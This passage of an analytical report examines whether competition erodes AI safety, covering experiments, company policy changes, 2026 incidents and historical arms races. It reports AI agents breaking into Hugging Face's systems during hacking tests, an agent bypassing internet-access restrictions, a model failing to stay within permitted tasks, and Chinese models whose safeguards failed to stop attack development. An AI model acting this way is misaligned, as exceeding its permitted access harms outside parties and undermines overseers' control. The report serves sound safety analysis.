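Many possible accidents fall between these extremes. If criminals use an open-weight model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer most, and the developer may lose little beyond its reputation. If an AI agent destroys a customer's data, the developer may lose the customer and face a lawsuit, so it has more reason to prevent this. If the race could end in a disaster that would destroy every company in it, each has a strong reason for caution, but each still ignores the losses it would impose on the others.

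Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society. Laws that make developers pay for damage could have a similar effect for accidents that a company can survive, but they would do much less to prevent a catastrophe that leaves no company to sue.

A government should in principle care more than a company about disasters that kill its citizens. But it may also mind a rival's victory much more, since losing could threaten the country's security as well as its income. In the basic model, this greater enmity makes the leader less careful, so putting governments in charge of the race wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

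## Do competitors cut safety in practice?

Competition has led AI companies to weaken some of their written safety promises, and Anthropic has named it as a reason. There is less evidence that it has reduced how much companies test their models. Contrary to a simple theory of racing, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some valuable work in 2026 after their models broke into real computer systems. Governments have also cited competition when arguing against safety rules, though China has competed hard while strictly regulating the dangers its leaders care about most.

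### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company that raced against another participant's.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each extra round. Unsafe development also paid better in every round:

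| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

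Taking a small risk could greatly increase a player's winnings. If two players are both safe for nine rounds, the expected length of a game, they tie and get 59 units each. If one of them is unsafe once, she wins outright with 110.4 units and her rival gets 8.6. Even in the 90% group, her chance of a setback is only 10%, so she can expect about 99 units on average.

If both players are always unsafe, they tie again but face the maximum risk:

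| Maximum chance of a setback | Expected payoff if both are always safe | Expected payoff if both are always unsafe | Actual share of unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Participants in the 90% group chose to be unsafe more than half of the time, even though it could be ruinous for both players. Being unsafe was hardly reckless in the 10% group, where two unsafe players did slightly better than two safe ones.

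Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they were unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group was less safe than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference. However, the researchers recruited that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they took nationality and other characteristics into account.

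They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's last move. In one version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of making an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker, although the paper's title emphasises it. When both players had just been safe, being one step behind raised the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). When a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

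Even the link with the rival's last move is less certain than it first appears, because some pairs may have contained two bold players. When the researchers allowed each pair to have its own general tendency to be unsafe, the link weakened and just missed statistical significance.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that every participant had a rival. The researchers needed a comparison group that faced the same choices and risks alone to find out whether competition makes people less careful. The prize was also worth far more than the earnings from all the other rounds, so the game resembles a winner-takes-all race more than the current AI market. A setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, while an AI company can also endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

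The experiment gives some evidence that unsafe behaviour is contagious. If that also holds for companies, one careless competitor could harm safety more than a general feeling of being in a race.

### What happened in 43 simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two others play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort between projects, and they can keep some of these decisions secret. Near the end, a team that has built an extremely powerful AI can deploy it, and a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

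*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In almost all of them, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to wait. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern.

This is striking because many players knew the dangers well. In at least 10 games, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or governance. Players running companies often lectured governments about safety but put most of their own research into making AI more capable, then rushed to finish the missing safety work just before deployment. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but at least one party usually broke the agreement in secret.

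In quite a few games, the losing bloc attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A government that fears such an attack has another reason to hurry, which the experiment with paired players couldn't capture.

These are the facilitators' recollections, not measurements. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They had no control group, such as teams that played without rivals or without a prize for winning.

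The rules also make a race likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. A team that waits on its final turn loses its chance to win, and no one actually dies after a bad roll of the dice. How the players raced is therefore more informative than the fact that they raced. One particularly useful finding is that people who understood the risks still left safety work until last.

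### What companies changed in their written policies

Real companies have more to lose than players do. Their public safety policies are the easiest part of their behaviour to check, because anyone can compare one version with the next.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level must also have them during development. But the revised version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

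- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of requests for help with serious attacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could argue that its stricter filters now prevent little harm because criminals will use the rival's model, and then lower its standard to anything above 60%. If every company had a clause allowing this, the least careful one would set the minimum for all of them.

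Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Still, the argument behind it is reasonable in some cases. A filter that annoys honest customers and doesn't stop criminals has little benefit. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen, and it would profit from deciding that it hadn't.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It had made that promise in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide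 standards by itself, but it promises to follow them in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

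But competition wasn't its only reason. In a blog post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high either.
- **Politics.** Governments had begun to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, so Anthropic could not count on rules that would bind everyone.
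- **Difficulty.** Some of the strongest protections may be impossible for one company. RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Only the political reason depends much on rivalry, since a company with no competitors would also struggle to measure biological risk or keep out a foreign intelligence agency. But the old policy would have required such a company to stop. Competition helps explain why Anthropic instead changed the policy when it saw that it might have to pause.

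The policy also says that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while others rush ahead, "has not yet arisen". The safeguards Anthropic had already introduced had been manageable, so it was preparing for future pressure. It also added some duties, including publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. These reports could reveal a danger, but no one is required to stop if they do.

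Competition can sometimes improve safety policies. Within months of Anthropic announcing its safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. How much Anthropic influenced them is uncertain, because it has an interest in taking credit and governments were pressing all three companies at the time. Publishing a policy also takes little effort, and it is harder to know whether companies would copy a safety measure that cost them a month of sales.

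### Did companies follow their policies?

A company can keep a strict policy but interpret it loosely. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of failing to add protections against misaligned behaviour to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for hacking. Misaligned behaviour means that an AI pursues goals its developer didn't intend. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that its framework required these protections only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

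OpenAI's framework can be read both ways. It requires a report on such protections for models at the High level, but the requirement appears in the entry on long-term independence. A cautious company would probably have added the protections anyway, since it couldn't be sure how independently the model might act. By July, OpenAI's models were reportedly working on their own for days, which made its defence much weaker.

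There have also been complaints about testing time. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. The length of a review means little unless we also know how much testing took place, because companies now automate many tests, and a computer may do in a day what once took a team several weeks. Shorter reviews would be direct evidence of cutting corners if they gave testers less time to find problems.

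### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its work because of safety concerns.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Much of its research on hacking and on Astra, its most advanced model, had to wait until it met a tougher security standard.

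OpenAI also began monitoring its most capable training runs more closely, which takes about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. With a fixed number of chips, a ten-week run would take about twelve weeks. This is one of the few public figures for how much extra computing power a safety measure needs. The added time suggests why a company might have put off the measure before the attack, when OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped.

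OpenAI's losses were limited. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), and began to release Astra on 3 September. Late that month it announced a broader pause in training and using its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

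Anthropic found that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted hacking tests by outside organisations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These decisions are strong evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI held back a model it could have sold, while its rivals kept releasing new ones. Its written policy may also have contributed to this restraint, because it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level.

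The pauses are weaker evidence that companies will act before anything goes wrong. Most followed attacks on outsiders or failures of containment. By then, continuing could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so a company that cared only about profit might also have stopped. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of prevention, because internal tests found the problem before the public could use the model. But OpenAI made that decision after two months of bad publicity, so we can't tell whether it would have done the same in June.

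### How Washington has used competition

American officials have often treated rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate AI. President Trump had already cited the American lead as a reason to avoid guardrails, and at the end of September 2026 he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 made the trade-off more explicit. It ranked the danger of moving too slowly above the danger of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its operators intend. We can't tell from the memorandum which tests the armed forces have skipped as a result, but an officer will now find it harder to argue for delaying a system to test it further.

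On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits. But Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI, so a company can sign it and still worry that its competitors will move faster. Audits could still help if they reveal failures that customers or investors would punish.

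It is hard to know how much competition with China influences these decisions, because a president who opposed regulation for other reasons could still warn about China to win support. If he also rejects safety rules that would barely delay American companies, competition with China is probably not his main reason.

Concerns about competition don't always prevent regulation, either. California and New York have passed laws requiring leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, even though most of the American companies competing in AI do business there.

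### China's rules and its models' safeguards

China's government regulates AI more heavily than Washington does, but it focuses on different dangers. Since August 2023, it has required many generative AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and keep out banned content, including political material. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and other content, visibly and in the file's metadata.

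Newer Chinese rules cover AI that imitates human companions. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some of their customised agents before the rules took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Beijing is therefore willing to make its companies give up products while they compete with American rivals.

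China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which official bodies published in 2024 and revised in 2025, is broader and covers the misuse of open-weight models and the loss of human control over AI. But it is guidance, so a company faces no direct penalty for ignoring it.

This difference may help explain the weaknesses foreign testers have found in Chinese models. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards didn't stop it from developing attacks or trying to break into a simulated company network. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended business on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. GLM-5.2's safeguards hadn't stopped it from developing attacks either.

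CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in the test, though more than the American ones. Well-known tricks for getting around its safeguards often made its answers less detailed. So Z.ai had apparently put some work into safety, or at least into refusals. But it published no results on safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking, which makes its safety work hard for outsiders to judge.

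CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter. Its comparison would therefore miss any filters Z.ai adds to its online service. This is partly fair for an open-weight model, since a criminal can also download it and avoid those filters, but the results describe the published model better than Z.ai's safety measures as a whole.

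Racing is one possible reason for the weak safeguards. A company trying to catch up may put its best engineers on coding ability and leave safety for later. There are at least three other explanations:

- **Open release makes safeguards less useful.** If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer has less reason to spend money on them.
- **The rules reward other work.** A Chinese company risks punishment if its chatbot produces banned political content. It has less to fear if its model helps someone find a flaw in Chrome.
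- **Money is short.** Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, so a large safety team would cost it a much bigger share of its income than it would cost OpenAI.

American limits on chip exports encouraged Chinese companies to publish open models, and companies also release models openly to win customers from larger rivals. The weak safeguards on Chinese models may therefore be a side effect of how these companies compete, even if nobody at Moonshot or Z.ai decided to skip a safety test to finish sooner.

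### Is the pressure from other companies or from China?

Public debate often conflates rivalry between companies with rivalry between countries. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google for customers, investors and engineers, while the United States competes with China for economic and military power. A treaty between the two governments could ease their rivalry without reducing competition between the companies.

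Domestic rivals probably put more immediate pressure on American companies than Chinese rivals do. The best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind in 2026, so a two-week pause would have used up little of the American lead. The same pause could have let another American company overtake OpenAI. The companies' policies also fit this view, since OpenAI's clause applies to "another frontier AI model developer" of any nationality and Anthropic's policy refers to competitors in general.

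Competition with China matters more for government policy. If the US government required every American developer to test each new model for a month, none would lose ground to another American company by testing. But officials who fear that China would gain from the delay may refuse to impose such a rule. Each company then has to decide for itself whether to test for a month, and its domestic competitors can gain on it if it does. Rivalry between states can therefore make companies less careful even if their executives rarely think about China.

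Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge fits this account, because the company cited both its competitors and the lack of government action. But the explanation is Anthropic's own, and a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise looks better if it blames reckless rivals than if it admits that the promise was inconvenient. Similarly, a company that pauses after an accident has an incentive to say it acted out of conscience.

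We can roughly compare OpenAI's words with its actions. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a High-level model for hacking. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 had roughly the hacking ability of an American model from February, but weaker safeguards. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that a rival had met the condition in its clause, and relaxed its own requirements. Instead, it made its training rules stricter in August. Those rules deal mostly with what OpenAI's models do inside the company, so they don't prove that it would also keep expensive limits on customers. They do suggest that OpenAI was more worried about another accident than tempted to match a careless competitor.

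There is good evidence that competition between companies has influenced their written promises, and fair evidence that rivalry with China has strengthened opposition in Washington to regulation. The evidence that either kind of competition has reduced testing is thin, mainly because companies publish little about their testing.

### What data would settle the question?

The most useful figures would be how many days and how much computing power each company uses for safety tests before a release. Researchers could then compare the tests that a rival's unexpected launch interrupted with those that had no such launch. Suppose a company plans 30 days of testing for each of its next 20 models. If it averages 29 days when no competitor launches a strong model during the tests, but 18 days when one does, competition is very likely to be the cause.

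Researchers could use the same figures to separate the effects of the two rivalries. If American companies shortened their testing after surprise releases from American rivals but not from Chinese ones, China would have little direct effect on how carefully American companies test. Researchers would also need to count the serious problems found in testing, because better tools might let testers do the same work in less time.

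Spending is harder to interpret. A company could double its safety budget while its total budget grew fivefold, so the share matters as well as the amount. Companies could also call ordinary product work "safety", so good accounts would list work on preventing rare disasters separately from the everyday reliability that customers pay for.

To find out why some Chinese companies' models have weak safeguards, researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one important way. If a company protected its closed models better than its open ones, open release would explain the weak safeguards better than haste would. The case that racing is to blame would be much stronger if safeguards were equally weak on both and became weaker whenever the company was trying to catch up.

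## What did earlier arms races do to safety?

Earlier arms races led people to take dangerous shortcuts, and governments sometimes hurried because they had misjudged a rival. But some people still worked carefully under great pressure, similar accidents happened without a race, and rivals occasionally helped each other avoid disaster.

### The German bomb that didn't exist

The United States built the atomic bomb because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl point out that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after his advisers told him that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans didn't know this, and Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to press ahead on the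 evidence they had.

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, became harder to defend after November 1944. That month an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that the Germans had no bomb. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why his colleagues stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers.

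The Manhattan Project's safety record was mixed. Its physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded it couldn't, so the race didn't stop them from checking the worst danger they could think of. But the army wanted to keep the test secret and didn't warn nearby families, and fallout drifted over their land.

A project that starts as a response to a rival can therefore continue after the original reason is gone. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the United States was still fighting Japan in 1945 and had another use for the bomb. AI companies would also carry on without a Chinese rival, because they compete with each other for customers.

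### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief in February 1959 by claiming that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that stayed secret until 2011, reports that American analysts accepted this claim as fact.

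The table compares the number of launchers American intelligence agencies expected with the number later analysis found. The early estimate is from February 1960, and the revised one is from September 1961.

| Date | Early estimate, most agencies | Early estimate, Air Force | Revised estimate | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
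| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The Soviet Union's first ICBM was hard to handle and couldn't hold its fuel for long, and Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few while they developed a better one. But they kept testing the first missile, so the analysts made the understandable mistake of assuming that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely.

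Some evidence suggested that the estimates were too high. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 15 by late August. One CIA analyst calculated that a force of about 500 missiles could require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen construction on that scale. The Air Force answered that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

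The armed services' estimates also tended to match their interests. In 1960 the Air Force predicted 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy predicted 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force ran the American ICBM programme and stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The evidence was thin enough that each service could interpret it to suit itself without lying.

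The argument over the gap also created dangers. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. Parkinson and Potter explain that the flight would have found launch sites and cast doubt on the estimates. Instead, the shootdown ended U-2 flights over the country.

Satellite photographs, the first usable ones taken in August 1960, settled the matter. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, called the missile gap a hoax. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force still estimated about 50. Belfield and Ruhl, quoting the former official Daniel Ellsberg, attribute the figure of exactly four to a 1961 estimate,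 but it comes from later analysis. The United States had about 40 ICBMs, so it was ahead whether the Soviet Union had four or 25.

Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American rush to build ICBMs hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The rush probably wasn't the only cause, because the Soviet Union wanted ICBMs too. According to a later estimate published by the U.S. State Department, the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 launchers in operation by October 1963.

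AI could produce similar mistakes. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and lead others to pursue abilities that nobody has. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show how capable the models inside it are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. But anyone can download and test China's open-weight models, and those tests provide far better evidence than the CIA had in 1959. A new "gap" is more likely to involve models that nobody outside a laboratory has seen, or a government's intentions.

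### When one side stopped

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly enlarged its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, reports at least 66 deaths. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the equipment without it.

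The case is strong evidence against the idea that a rival will stop if you do. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty had no inspections that could have shown otherwise. The case is poor evidence that racing causes accidents, though, since the Soviet programme grew after its main competitor had left. Secrecy explains more of the danger, because outsiders couldn't criticise the site's safety and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

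The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, because it already had nuclear weapons and its generals doubted that germs would be useful in battle. Either country would lose much more by giving up frontier AI.

Rival states may also react to each other less than people think. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about defence, argues that "arms race" is a misleading metaphor even for nuclear weapons. It cites three Cold War studies prompted by the worry that the action-reaction model behind it had badly distorted American policy. If a government arms mainly for its own reasons, such as pressure from its generals or industries, a rival's restraint or build-up will affect it less than the model predicts.

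### How often are claims of a race false?

Belfield and Ruhl call the American atomic bomb project and the rush for ICBMs "mistaken sprints". They don't claim that every fear of a rival is false, but they recommend collecting better intelligence and judging it calmly. They think better information in 1942 could have freed up the resources of the bomb project, which used 0.4% of American economic output in 1944. They argue that the Soviet Union built its own bomb sooner because it could steal American secrets.

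Two mistaken sprints don't show how common such mistakes are, because they were chosen as examples of error. Governments also underestimate their rivals. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Western governments didn't learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a scientist defected in 1989.

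Belfield and Ruhl applied their warning to talk of an "AI gap" with China when the American lead looked comfortable. The best Chinese models are now only four to eight months behind, so it is no longer wrong to say that China is close. There is much less evidence that China is sprinting towards superintelligence, and this claim more closely resembles the fear of a German bomb.

### The Windscale fire

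Britain built two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. It had worked with the United States during the war, but the Americans then stopped sharing information about weapons. According to La Radioactivité's *Windscale accident*, Britain began the programme urgently in 1946 to remain a great power. The first reactor started in October 1950 and the second eight months later.

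Each reactor, or "pile", had a graphite core and was cooled by air. La Radioactivité attributes the accident to these two choices, because graphite can burn and air feeds a fire. Haste was one reason for the design, but British engineers had also rejected water cooling because they thought a loss of water could cause a worse accident.

Later decisions reduced the margin for error. During commissioning in 1950, managers working to what Lowry (2017) calls a "pressing timetable" decided to trim metal from the fins of the fuel cartridges to improve the first pile's performance. The government then wanted a hydrogen bomb, so staff had to make tritium, a form of hydrogen, in piles that were not designed for it. According to Today I Found Out's *The Windscale Nuclear Disaster*, a popular history, the changes affected how the fuel cooled and created hot spots that the temperature sensors missed.

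Graphite in a reactor gradually stores energy, so the operators periodically had to heat it to release the energy. They began doing this on 7 October 1957 and found the reactor on fire three days later. They eventually put the fire out with water, which could have caused an explosion.

Chimney filters limited the damage from the Windscale accident. The physicist John Cockcroft had recommended them, but the builders ignored his concern until the chimneys were up and then had to fit the filters at the top. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) recounts that many engineers mocked the filters as "Cockcroft's follies" and credits them with preventing a disaster. Significant quantities of radioactive material still escaped, according to the official inquiry's *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the inquiry's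 full report secret, partly because he feared that it would discourage the Americans from working with Britain again.

Windscale shows how a series of decisions made under pressure can use up a safety margin, even if each decision looks reasonable by itself. But serious nuclear accidents also happen without an arms race. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American commercial power station, has the same rating as Windscale, 5 on the international severity scale. The better evidence that competition contributed to the Windscale fire is that particular faults can be traced to particular demands, such as the demand for tritium for the hydrogen bomb.

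AI companies also give systems tasks that their designers didn't plan for, and the companies' tests can miss a problem just as the temperature sensors did. Unlike a reactor, which stays in one place, an AI model can be copied, so thousands of people may be running it by the time anyone discovers a fault.

### Deaths in the rocket programmes

Soviet engineers were hurrying to catch up with the United States in missiles, even as Americans worried about a missile gap in the Soviets' favour. The second Soviet ICBM, the R-16, was meant to replace the cumbersome first model. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, wanted a test launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November 1960. On 24 October technicians were repairing a fully fuelled missile on the launch pad when its second-stage engine fired. The explosion killed around 100 people, including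 Nedelin, who had been sitting close to the missile.

Safety rules would have required the crew to drain the fuel first, which would have delayed the launch by weeks. Parkinson and Potter report that the test range stood idle for three months after the accident, until a launch on 2 February 1961. Moscow Radio announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

Two accidents in 1967 followed a similar pattern. On 27 January a fire killed three American astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, during a launch-pad rehearsal for the mission later named Apollo 1. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which a spark can start a fierce fire, and the crew couldn't open the hatch in time. On 24 April the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. Soviet officials had approved the mission even though every earlier uncrewed Soyuz test flight had gone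 wrong.

Soviet secrecy may have made the Apollo 1 fire more likely. In March 1961 a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet government hid the accident until the 1980s. A warning might have led NASA to reconsider using pure oxygen in its cabin, but it might also have changed nothing, because NASA already knew of oxygen fires in American test chambers.

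Both countries then paused crewed flights, NASA for about 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft and the Soviet Union for 18 months. The United States still landed people on the Moon in July 1969, so a country can make a long pause for safety and still win a race. But NASA was lucky that the Soviet programme was in trouble for most of the same period.

These deaths also differ from the risks of AI because the astronauts were volunteers who knew that spaceflight was dangerous, and engineers could examine the wreckage and fix the fault. An AI accident may harm people who had no say in taking the risk, like the staff of Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

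### The naval race before 1914

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones obsolete. Germany had already begun to expand its navy and now built ships of the same kind. The new design gave Britain a head start, but it also reduced the value of Britain's large fleet of older battleships, so Germany had less catching up to do. A new method of building AI could similarly reduce the lead of a country that is ahead with the current one.

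In 1909 British politicians feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its battleship construction. The British government had planned to order four new battleships but ordered eight. The German fleet then grew more slowly than the pessimists had predicted. Germany was straining its budget, and from 1912 it gave priority to its army because it also had to prepare for a war with France and Russia. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17.

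Britain therefore won the race mostly by spending more, without a treaty, and still had to fight the war. Competition had also encouraged unsafe habits on its ships. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, three British battlecruisers blew up and more than 3,000 sailors died. Historians often blame crews for keeping explosives outside the protected magazines and leaving doors open so that they could fire faster. The German navy had tightened its rules after nearly losing a ship the same way in 1915.

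Countries are less likely to exhaust themselves in this way over AI. Battleships earned nothing, so each one made the next harder to afford. AI companies have paying customers, and their income can fund more chips. Investors could still lose patience if that income grows too slowly.

### Do arms races lead to war?

War is the greatest danger of an arms race, and it can start by mistake. *Racing Towards Risk* (2025), a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), includes inadvertent use of nuclear weapons among the risks of building up arsenals of them.

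The political scientist Michael Wallace tested the link between arms races and war in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He checked whether both sides had been arming unusually fast before each of 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Paul Diehl repeated the test in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) and got a very different result.

| | Disputes after a mutual build-up | Share that became wars | Other disputes | Share that became wars |
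|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 82% (23 wars) | 71 | 4% (3 wars) |
| Diehl | 12 | 25% (3 wars) | 74 | 14% (10 wars) |

Much of the apparent strength of Wallace's result comes from how he counted. He treated each pair of countries as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied most of his 26 wars. If three allies fight two enemies, for example, one war becomes six cases, and they aren't independent of each other. Diehl combined such cases and used a simpler measure of a build-up, based on how fast both countries' military spending had risen over the previous three years.

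In Diehl's figures, disputes still led to war more often after a mutual build-up, but the difference rests on very few cases. Only three such disputes became wars. If one of them had been settled instead, the share ending in war would have been 17%, close to the 14% for other disputes. The other ten of his 13 wars began without a mutual build-up. Later work by Susan Sample again found a link between build-ups and war, though mostly in disputes before 1945.

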